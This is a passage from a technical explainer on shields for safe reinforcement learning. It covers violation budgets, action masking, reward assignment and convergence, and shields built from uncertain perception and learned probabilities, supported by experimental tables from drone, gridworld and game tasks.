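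The guarantee applies to every policy the agent follows during training as well as to the final one. But it only limits the probability of a violation in each run, and training takes many runs. With a limit of 0.05, a thousand training runs could include about 50 violations on average. Anyone who trains a real robot this way has to consider the number of runs when choosing the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within the limit. In practice, a program only approximates β, and if the approximation is too low, the shield could accept budgets that no policy can keep to. Standard value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly, approaches β from below, so the researchers use interval iteration, a variant that also computes an upper bound. The closer this bound is to β,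 the closer the best shielded policy comes to the optimum, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

The drawback is that learning becomes harder, because each state now includes a continuous number and each action includes a budget for every state that might follow.

### Why the agent has to divide the budget itself

Heck and colleagues prove that a simpler design, in which the shield does all the accounting and the agent is unchanged, cannot work perfectly. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield based only on the agent's past and current choices can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

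The proof uses an example with five states. A coin toss sends the agent to a left or right room, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails. When the agent picks the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but allowing the fatal action in both rooms lets an unsafe policy through.

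A violation budget avoids the problem because the agent must assign a budget to each room before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. However, the shield no longer works with every agent, because an existing agent that outputs only actions does not supply budgets.

For agents of that kind, Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that chance could have led to but didn't, so it allows the fatal action in both rooms and can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations, so it allows the fatal action in neither room. It always keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it was overly cautious.

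Their most useful shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a record of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if even the riskiest policy the set would then permit stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the record. In the two-room example, the shield allows the fatal action in whichever room comes first and blocks it in the other.

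The test was a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 0.2 and an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, the agent's risk was 0.240. A shield that tolerated no risk allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from the record allowed 66% and kept the risk at 0.200. A memoryless version, which ignored how the agent had reached its current state, allowed only 24%.

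### Permissive policies

A permissive policy, which gives the agent a list of permitted actions in each state, can also guarantee a limit on total risk. The total risk stays within the limit however the agent chooses from these lists. In the four-step mission, such a policy can permit B at only one step. The designer has to choose that step in advance, and if the agent has no use for B then, it cannot use B at another step instead. A permissive policy with memory could permit B at any step until the agent has used it once, but it would have to keep track of whether the agent has used B.

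*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises permissive policies for blocking actions because of earlier risks, even when those risks did no harm. A violation budget does the same when it blocks the second B after the agent has survived the first. This is unavoidable if the limit applies to the whole mission, because an agent that could take a new risk each time it survived one would eventually exceed any such limit. The criticism makes sense only if the limit is meant for each decision separately.

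Computation is a more serious obstacle. Heck and colleagues note that the usual task, finding a permissive policy that scores best on some overall measure of freedom, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Jansen and colleagues add that no single permissive policy allows everything the others allow, so a designer may need to deploy several. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier shield of this type as sound but overly conservative.

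### How the budget performs in experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated environments:

| Environment | States in the safety model | Limit on the probability of a violation | Maximum steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Grid with bombs, 9 × 9 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Grid with bombs, 15 × 15 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 |
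| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

In the streaming task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast download mode more than 20 times. Each move had a 0.1 probability of going in a random wrong direction in the grids with bombs, and a 0.04 probability on the bridges.

The researchers trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the shield. They also trained agents with a Lagrangian version of PPO and with Constrained Policy Optimization, both of which limit expected cost. They usually averaged the results over 10 runs.

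The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the bomb and bridge environments, its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent. The difference was large only on the bridges, where the unshielded agent quickly learned to head straight for the goal and ignore the lava, while the shielded agent had to find a safer route.

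The two methods with cost limits seemed to learn to stay within them but earned much less reward than the shielded agent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were slowing these methods down, so they raised the limit to 0.5 and repeated some of the tests, with three runs each. Constrained Policy Optimization then found the best policy in the streaming task and the small bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian method still failed in both. On the larger bomb grid and the bridges, neither method settled on a good policy within a million steps.

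The shielded agent was given the exact probability of every transition that mattered for safety, so it had an advantage, as it did in the earlier comparison with cost-limit methods. The results still show that the budget is practical for a model with more than 100,000 states if those probabilities are available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to probabilities estimated from data.

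## How does a shield change what the agent learns?

Actions that a shield blocks never reach the environment, so the agent never experiences their consequences. The effect on learning depends on whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses, and on what the agent records about a blocked action.

### Masking

A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden. In PPO, a neural network assigns each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The masked version sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. For a safe action *a* in state *s*,

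π_masked(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) / Σ π(*b* | *s*)

where the sum runs over all safe actions *b*. If the network gives north, east and south probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield forbids north, the agent picks east with probability 0.6 and south with probability 0.4.

Deep Q-learning uses values instead of probabilities. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to add a mask. When the agent explores, it picks at random among the safe actions, and otherwise it picks the safe action with the highest value. After each step, training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

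*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the maximum must run only over actions *a*′ that are safe in the next state *s*′. Without this restriction, the estimate could depend on an attractive action that the shield will never allow. The agent would never try that action, so no experience would correct the mistake.

### Replacement and ranked lists

A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest *Q*-value, which disturbs the learned policy least. The shield can also choose at random among the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the rule affects exploration. A fixed substitute gives the agent a lot of experience with one action, while a random substitute spreads the extra experience evenly.

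If the agent submits a ranked list, it can learn about several actions from a single step. For example, if all three actions it ranks are unsafe, the shield executes a fourth, and the agent can update its estimates for all four.

### Which action gets the reward?

Suppose a robot beside a cliff chooses "forward", the shield substitutes "left", and the environment returns a reward of 1. The agent can credit "left" with this reward, but it also has to decide what to record for "forward". Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options.

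One option is to punish the choice with a negative reward. The agent then learns that "forward" is a bad choice here without ever falling off the cliff. However, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, since the agent may not have learned to avoid all of them by the time training stops.

The other option is to give "forward" the same reward as "left". This is accurate while the shield is on, because both choices have the same effect. But the agent then has no reason to avoid "forward", and its best policy may well include it. The shield must therefore stay on after training in both cases. Without it, a robot trained with equal rewards might drive off the cliff.

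Whether to record the executed action as well depends on the learning algorithm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise advises training the critic, which estimates values, on the executed action. This suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO are designed for data from their own policy, so substituted actions can distort their updates.

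Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. When the shield replaced unsafe actions, the agents did best if they recorded their original choice with a penalty. On average, these agents earned more reward than unshielded agents and needed the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action instead made performance worse.

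### Why learning still converges

Many learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any MDP, under certain conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this guarantee still applies with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

Let *s* be the state of the environment and *q* the state of the shield. The new MDP has the pairs (*s*, *q*) as its states. For a pre-shield, it is enough to delete the unsafe actions from each pair. For a post-shield, let σ(*s*, *q*, *a*) be the action that the shield executes when the agent chooses *a*. The new transition probabilities and rewards are

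*P*′((*s*, *q*), *a*, (*s*′, *q*′)) = *P*(*s*, σ(*s*, *q*, *a*), *s*′)

*R*′((*s*, *q*), *a*) = *R*(*s*, σ(*s*, *q*, *a*))

where *q*′ is the state that the shield moves to after this step, and any other shield state has probability zero. The next state and the reward depend only on the current pair and the agent's action, which is all that an MDP requires. The algorithm can treat the shield as part of the environment.

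The argument requires the shield to stay the same throughout learning, because otherwise the same choice in the same state could start to have a different effect. A post-shield that picks substitutes at random must also keep its probabilities fixed for each situation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates its shield during training, reports trade-offs between safety and exploration.

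The agent must also see the shield's state. Suppose the water tank's valve is closed and the level is 50 litres. If the valve has been closed for one second, the shield replaces "open" with "close", but after three seconds it lets "open" through. An agent that sees only the level and the valve's position can't tell these situations apart, so "open" seems to work unpredictably. The agent doesn't need to see the shield's state if the rule concerns only the present moment and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction.

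The convergence argument does not cover deep Q-learning and other methods that use neural networks, which have no general convergence proof even without a shield. Convergence also does not guarantee a good policy. If a shield allowed only one action in each state, every algorithm would converge at once, even if those actions were poor.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive shield does not lower the reward the agent can eventually reach. The proof concerns safety filters, which are control engineering's counterpart to post-shields and work on the original system instead of a finite abstraction. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. Every policy is safe when it runs through such a filter, and the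 filter leaves every safe policy unchanged. The best policy under the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that training starts in safe states, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The same filter must also stay on after training.

A shield computed from a crude abstraction can fall short of this ideal. For example, if the water tank's most energy-efficient policy opens the valve at 94 litres, the shielded agent cannot learn that policy, even if the real outflow makes opening the valve at that level safe.

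### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks in 2017:

| Task | What the shield had to ensure | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
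| Driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | the submarine surfaces before its oxygen runs out, but not without divers if it has enough oxygen | not given | no violations, no change in learning |
| Water tank | the level and valve rules | under 1 second | same final policy, reached much sooner |

In the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected actions found the best path. Agents that submitted one action at a time or received penalties learned a worse path. Penalizing corrected actions therefore does not always help, although it did in the drone results of Krasowski and colleagues.

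The driving and Seaquest tasks show that a shield can be much simpler than the agent it protects. The driving agent used deep Q-learning to choose among eight headings based on the car's exact position and direction. Its shield only needed to know which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors to supply this information.

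### Two drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two newer demonstrations, both with a pre-shield and masked PPO. In one, a delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee held however that drone behaved. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

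In the other demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used absolute risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The unshielded agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it took a long detour around them.

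In this task, the agents with moderate shields (thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05) learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with the strictest shield (a threshold of 0). The strictest shield ruled out a good route.

### Why blocking actions can speed up learning

The simplest explanation is that a shielded agent wastes less time on failures. If a crash ends the run, an agent that cannot crash gathers more useful experience from each one. Oh and colleagues saw this in a simulation where a car earned reward by driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Going faster made the car more likely to hit the wall, and a filter that prevented collisions sped up learning considerably. The filter made less difference in a task where the car had to reach a fixed goal, because the direct route was often safe.

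*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. The paper studies games where many actions are useless or dangerous in most states. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. An unmasked agent also tries to descend in many other places, which achieves nothing, so training lowers the probability of descending there. Because the same network handles every state, the probability also falls at staircases the agent has not yet reached.

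They prove a bound on this effect for a simplified network. If the agent has *n* actions and starts by choosing among them evenly, then after *T* training steps the probability of the action in the unvisited state is at most

e^(−*K*ₜ) / *n*

where *K*ₜ is the sum of the effects of the *T* steps. The bound requires that the action is always worse than some valid action in the visited states, and that the network represents the visited and unvisited states in a similar way.

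In Craftax, the unmasked agent's probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, the probability was usually between 0.5 and 1. The mask mainly sped up learning, since the unmasked agent had nearly caught up by the end of training, with an average return of 43.9 against 45.6.

Each effect in the formula grows with how much worse the action is than the policy's average. A large penalty for unsafe actions should therefore make the problem worse, including when a post-shield triggers the penalty. A mask avoids this problem because forbidden actions produce no training signal.

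### What happens when the shield is removed

For the same reason, an agent trained with a mask never learns when an action is forbidden. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from their trained Craftax agent, its return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and used these predictions in place of the true mask, the agent reached 43.2, about the same as an agent that had never used a mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough to play a game but does not provide the shield's guarantee.

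Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured a similar effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Parts of the figure lay outside the permitted area, so the drone had to cut those parts short to stay safe. The researchers trained some agents with a safety filter and a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. They then tested all agents with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

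| How the agent was trained | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the agents came to depend on the filter and could barely fly without it. A larger penalty restored their performance, but every group of agents broke the limits once the filter was removed.

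The first row shows the opposite problem. Adding a filter to an agent trained without one cut its return by about a tenth. A post-shield can be attached to a finished agent, but the agent will usually do better if it has trained with the shield.

### Other costs

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that the filter made each training step take about five times as long, although the agent needed only 40% as many steps to reach a return of 200. The filter is more worthwhile when steps are already slow or hard to collect. In a more detailed, slower simulation, it added only about 14% to the time per step. On a real drone, data are usually harder to get than computation, so needing fewer steps matters even more.

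A related problem is chattering, in which the agent keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back, so the drone moves jerkily. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links such oscillations to minimal interference, because a shield that intervenes only at the last safe moment lets the agent repeatedly reach the edge of the safe region. In the figure-of-eight task, training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 more than halved the rate at which the drone's controls changed.

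Blocking actions can also make learning worse. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that unmodified safeguards lowered performance even in tasks where the best action was safe. For a safeguard that moves each unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, adding a term to the training objective removed most of this drop in performance. At least part of the drop therefore came from how the safeguard interacted with the learning algorithm rather than from the actions it ruled out.

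### Tempest and Minigrid Safe

Setting up a shield also takes work. Pranger and Könighofer argue that this is why few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, even though the theory is well developed. Their TempestPy library builds on Tempest, a tool that computes shields for environments with random outcomes. Tempest produces a lookup table that users previously had to connect to their training software by hand. TempestPy adds a wrapper around the environment that either masks the agent's actions or replaces unsafe ones, and the user needs only a few lines of Python.

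The user still has to supply a labelling function and a model written in PRISM, a specialised language. Minigrid Safe, a collection of small grid worlds, generates the model automatically from the definition of the environment. The grids can include slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving agents.

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated the process on two grids, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles without sliding into lava. With shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, but the shield was designed for the worst moves the opponent could make. The shielded agent quickly learned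 to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

The automatic translation works because the grid's definition already contains every rule of the environment. A robot or a road has no such definition, so someone still has to build the model, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. They plan to add automatic translations for other simulators, including one for robotics.

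## Where does the shield's model of the world come from, and what if it is wrong?

The proof that a shield works assumes that the abstraction allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and that the labelling function reports the facts correctly. The proof cannot establish either assumption. For small tasks, an engineer writes the abstraction and the labelling function by hand. For systems that nobody understands well enough to do this, researchers have started to estimate parts of the model from data, which gives statistical confidence instead of certainty.

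### What the abstraction must allow

The first assumption requires the abstraction to allow everything the real environment can do, but it may also allow behaviour that never happens. The abstraction can therefore have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many, and the engineer need not know exactly how the environment behaves.

Underestimating the maximum inflow is worse than overestimating it. Suppose that up to 3 litres a second can flow into the hot-water tank, but the engineer assumed at most 2. The shield then lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the valve must stay open for three seconds. If nobody draws any water, the level can rise to 96, then 99, then 102 litres, and the tank overflows. A shield designed for 3 litres a second would forbid opening the valve above 90. If the engineer instead assumes 3 litres when the real maximum is 2, the only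 effect is that the agent can't open the valve at 91, 92 or 93 litres.

In the first case, the mistake is detectable after one second. With the valve open at 93 litres, the abstraction allows a next reading of 93, 94 or 95, but the sensor shows 96. However, the standard construction treats the game as won once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield blocks no actions from then on.

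Alshiekh and colleagues note that the same event proves the abstraction is wrong, so a designer can make better use of it by having it trigger an alarm or an emergency procedure. In the tank, an emergency procedure could close the valve at 96 litres, which would break the three-second rule but prevent the overflow.

But such an alarm can come too late. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and people draw 1 litre a second for the next two seconds. The level rises to 95 and then 97, and the abstraction allows both readings. Then people turn off their taps and the level jumps to 100, so the tank is already overflowing when a reading first contradicts the model.

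### When the labels are wrong

An error in the labelling function can be even harder to detect. Suppose the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, as the engineer assumed, but the sensor always reads 1 litre too low. At a true level of 94 litres, the shield receives a reading of 93 and lets the agent open the valve. The sensor then shows 95, 97 and 99. The abstraction allows this rise in the worst case, so the readings don't reveal the error, but the true levels are 96, 98 and 100, and the tank overflows.

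*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The early experiments mostly avoided this problem. In the Seaquest game, for example, the shield got its facts directly from the simulator.

### Shields that do not know the exact state

A sensor can also be accurate but incomplete. A robot that sees only two cells in each direction does not know the position of a patrolling robot outside that range. The usual model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent can then keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state based on all the agent's past actions and observations.

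*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield whose model only has to specify which transitions and observations are possible, not how probable they are. The shield tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states the system could be in. After each action, a program collects all the states that the action could have led to from any state in the set, then deletes those that could not have produced the new observation.

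The agent must never enter a bad state and must reach a goal with probability 1. Because this requirement is absolute, whether some policy can meet it depends only on which states are possible, not on the probabilities. The shield therefore treats each set of possible states as one position and allows an action only if the agent can still meet the requirement from every set that could come next. If a robot may be in either of two cells, and moving east from one of them leads into a pit, the shield forbids moving east.

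A shield of this kind can lead the agent to gather information. In one test task, Evade, the agent must reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot, and it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point in a sample run, the shield blocked two moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent chose to scan, which narrows down where the robot could be and can allow more moves.

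Carr and colleagues also prove how accurate the list of transitions has to be. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model must again contain every transition that can really happen, and extra ones do no harm. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could make the goal seem reachable from a dead end.

They tested the shield in six grid tasks with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm. The table gives the average number of violations per task over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

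| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The researchers faded the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent met the consequences of unsafe actions gradually. This preserved most of the safety but not the guarantee. They also gave some unshielded agents the set of possible states as an extra input. These agents often learned faster but still made unsafe choices, because an agent can know which states it might be in without knowing where an action will lead.

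### Learned perception

Tracking the set of possible states works well if each observation rules out most states. A neural network that interprets camera images rarely rules out any state completely. If it confuses two very different states once in ten thousand images, the shield must keep both in the set, and soon no action is safe in every state in the set.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested the method of Carr and colleagues on TaxiNet, a task in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. The model has 16 states, which describe how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points. Scarbro and Mangal found no set of possible states from which the aircraft could be guaranteed to stay safe, so the shield blocked it from the start.

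Scarbro and Mangal therefore reintroduce the probabilities. They start with an ordinary shield that assumes the true state is known. Then they run the perception network on labelled data and count how often it reports each observation in each true state. Because the data are limited, they put a confidence interval around each resulting frequency.

While the system runs, the shield tracks every belief that fits the observations so far for some choice of error rates within the intervals. This set soon becomes too complicated to compute exactly, so the shield computes an outer bound, with a lowest and a highest probability for each state. It allows an action only if, under every belief within these bounds, the probability that the ordinary shield would allow it is at least *c*, a threshold the designer chooses.

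Their example has two states that never change. The current probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports an observation that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 · 0.7) / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is

(0.6 · 0.9) / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) ≈ 0.87

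The shield allows an action that is safe only in state 1 if *c* is 0.5 but not if *c* is 0.6. A shield that used only the midpoint of each interval would estimate the probability of state 1 as about 0.73 and allow the action in both cases.

The method comes with a guarantee, but a weak one. Let *g* be the smallest probability with which an action approved by the ordinary shield keeps the system in its safe region for one more step. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least

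(*c* · *g*)ᴴ

The designer can make the condition on the error rates hold with any chosen confidence by using wide enough intervals. But the bound falls quickly. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.95, the highest threshold in the experiments, it is about 36% after 20 steps.

The results also show the downside of caution. A run could end in failure, finish safely, or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The table below compares the shield based on intervals with one that uses a single best estimate of each error rate, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures over 200 runs. Obstacle is a grid task with 50 states but only three different observations.

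| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Obstacle | intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacle | single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |

Getting stuck is acceptable only if the system can stop safely or a person can take over in time. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, 97% to 99% of runs ended safely with every shield that could be computed. In a task with 344 states, the interval method was too slow to use.

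An earlier design does not track beliefs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a classifier return a set of answers instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true answer, for example 95% of the time, and the method uses separate labelled data to determine how large the sets must be. The shield allows an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set.

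The 95% holds only if the labelled data resemble what the system encounters in use. Scarbro and colleagues collected their 5,500 images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, but a shielded robot's positions are not random, because they depend on its actions and the shield. For this reason, the main text leaves the proof of local safety to future work, although the abstract describes the shield as locally safe.

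In simulations, a higher confidence level led to fewer failures but larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. Scarbro and Mangal later compared this conformal shield with their own interval shield on TaxiNet, using the same perception data for both. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

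Estimating a separate error rate for each state solves the problem of changing routes, because the chance of misreading a given position does not depend on how the robot got there. The error rates still depend on the weather and lighting, so if the labelled images contain no fog, neither the intervals nor the guarantee covers foggy conditions.

### Estimating the probabilities of the environment

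The methods for perception assume the designer knows how the environment responds to each action, but often this too has to be learned from data. The simplest approach is to count how often each action led to each next state and treat the frequencies as exact probabilities. But a frequency from a few trials can be far too optimistic. If a robot tries an action 100 times in some state and never crashes, the estimated crash probability is zero, although the real one could easily be 1% or 2%.

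In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals instead, as Scarbro and Mangal do for perception. For an event that never occurred in *N* trials, the upper end of such an interval is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/*N*)

where τ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. With 100 trials and τ = 0.05, the crash probability could be as high as 3.6%. A model usually contains many unknown probabilities, and all the intervals have to be right at once. If there are 1,000 of them, τ must be 0.00005 for an overall confidence of 95%, and the upper end rises to about 10%.

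Even many trials cannot by themselves prove that a transition is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough trials can show that the observed transitions leave too little probability for an unseen one.

The intervals define a set *U*(*s*, *a*) of plausible probability distributions over next states for each state *s* and action *a*. A model of this kind is called a robust MDP. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst distribution from the set at every step. The smallest risk of ever reaching an unsafe state is then the smallest solution of

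β(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe, and otherwise

β(*s*) = minₐ max_μ Σ μ(*s*′) · β(*s*′)

where μ ranges over the distributions in *U*(*s*, *a*) and the sum runs over all next states *s*′. The only change from the calculation with known probabilities is the maximum over μ. The violation budget changes in the same way. The budgets *b*(*s*′) that the agent assigns to the next states must now satisfy

max_μ Σ μ(*s*′) · *b*(*s*′) ≤ *q*

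so that the agent stays within its current budget *q* even in the worst case.

In the four-step mission with a limit of 0.10, the risky action B failed with probability 0.06. Suppose 0.06 is only an estimate and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.09. The agent may still choose B once, but its budget afterwards is at most 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, instead of 0.043. If the interval reached 0.12, the shield would never let the agent choose B with probability 1. A shield that relied on the estimate of 0.06 would allow it, and a single use of B would break the limit if the true value were 0.12.

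Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results about this shield, the first of which is soundness. If the abstraction is finite and the worst-case risk β at the start is no greater than the limit *p*, then the agent always has a permitted choice, and every policy that obeys the shield violates the specification with probability at most *p*, whichever distributions in the sets are the true ones. This still holds if the program uses an upper bound on β instead of the exact value, provided the bound satisfies the recursion with "at least" in place of "equals".

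The second result is that the shield costs little or no reward, which requires two more conditions. The risk at the start must be strictly below *p*. The abstraction must also preserve enough detail that each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to at most one sequence of real states. Let *d* be the largest difference between the β the program uses and the exact one, and let *B* be a bound on the size of the total return. For every policy that is safe in the worst case, there is then a shielded policy whose return is lower by at most 2*B*ε, where

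ε = *d* / (*d* + *p* − β(start))

For example, if *d* is 0.001, *p* is 0.05 and the initial risk is 0.03, then ε is about 0.048. If β is exact, *d* is zero and there is no loss.

Both results hold in the real environment if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, which happens with probability at least 95% in the experiments. The reward guarantee is looser when there are few samples, because a policy can be safe in the real environment but unsafe for some distribution in the sets. As the number of samples grows, the sets shrink and this difference disappears.

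The researchers compared four shields on six simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One shield had the true probabilities, one used observed frequencies, and two used probability intervals, only one of which knew in advance which transitions exist. The tasks included two versions of Pac-Man, with 4,624 states in the safety model, and a grid in which an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medical station within ten steps and stay there for one more. This rule must hold with probability 0.99, and the model has 4,950 states when it includes the memory needed to track the rule.

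Both interval shields met the required safety level wherever they could be computed. The shield based on frequencies often missed it with small and medium samples, even though agents using it frequently earned high rewards. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no interval shield existed, as in the version of Pac-Man with slippery moves. With more data, agents using the interval shields earned rewards approaching those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

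The experiments measured safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, averaged over three runs, which is too few to confirm a probability of 0.99. The support for the robust shield therefore comes mostly from the proofs. The measurements are better evidence against using plain frequencies, since some of the failures with that method were large enough to show up in a small sample.

### Learning the model while acting

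Collecting thousands of samples for every state and action requires a simulator that can start from any state, including states next to a disaster. A robot in the real world has to gather data by acting, so it needs protection before it has the data to compute a shield.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The agent records what happens as it learns, and after every 1,000 episodes a program updates the probability estimates and computes a new shield from them.

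The designer has to decide how the shield should treat actions it knows little about. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it can block untried actions along with those that have proved dangerous, and the agent then never collects the data that would show which untried actions are harmless.

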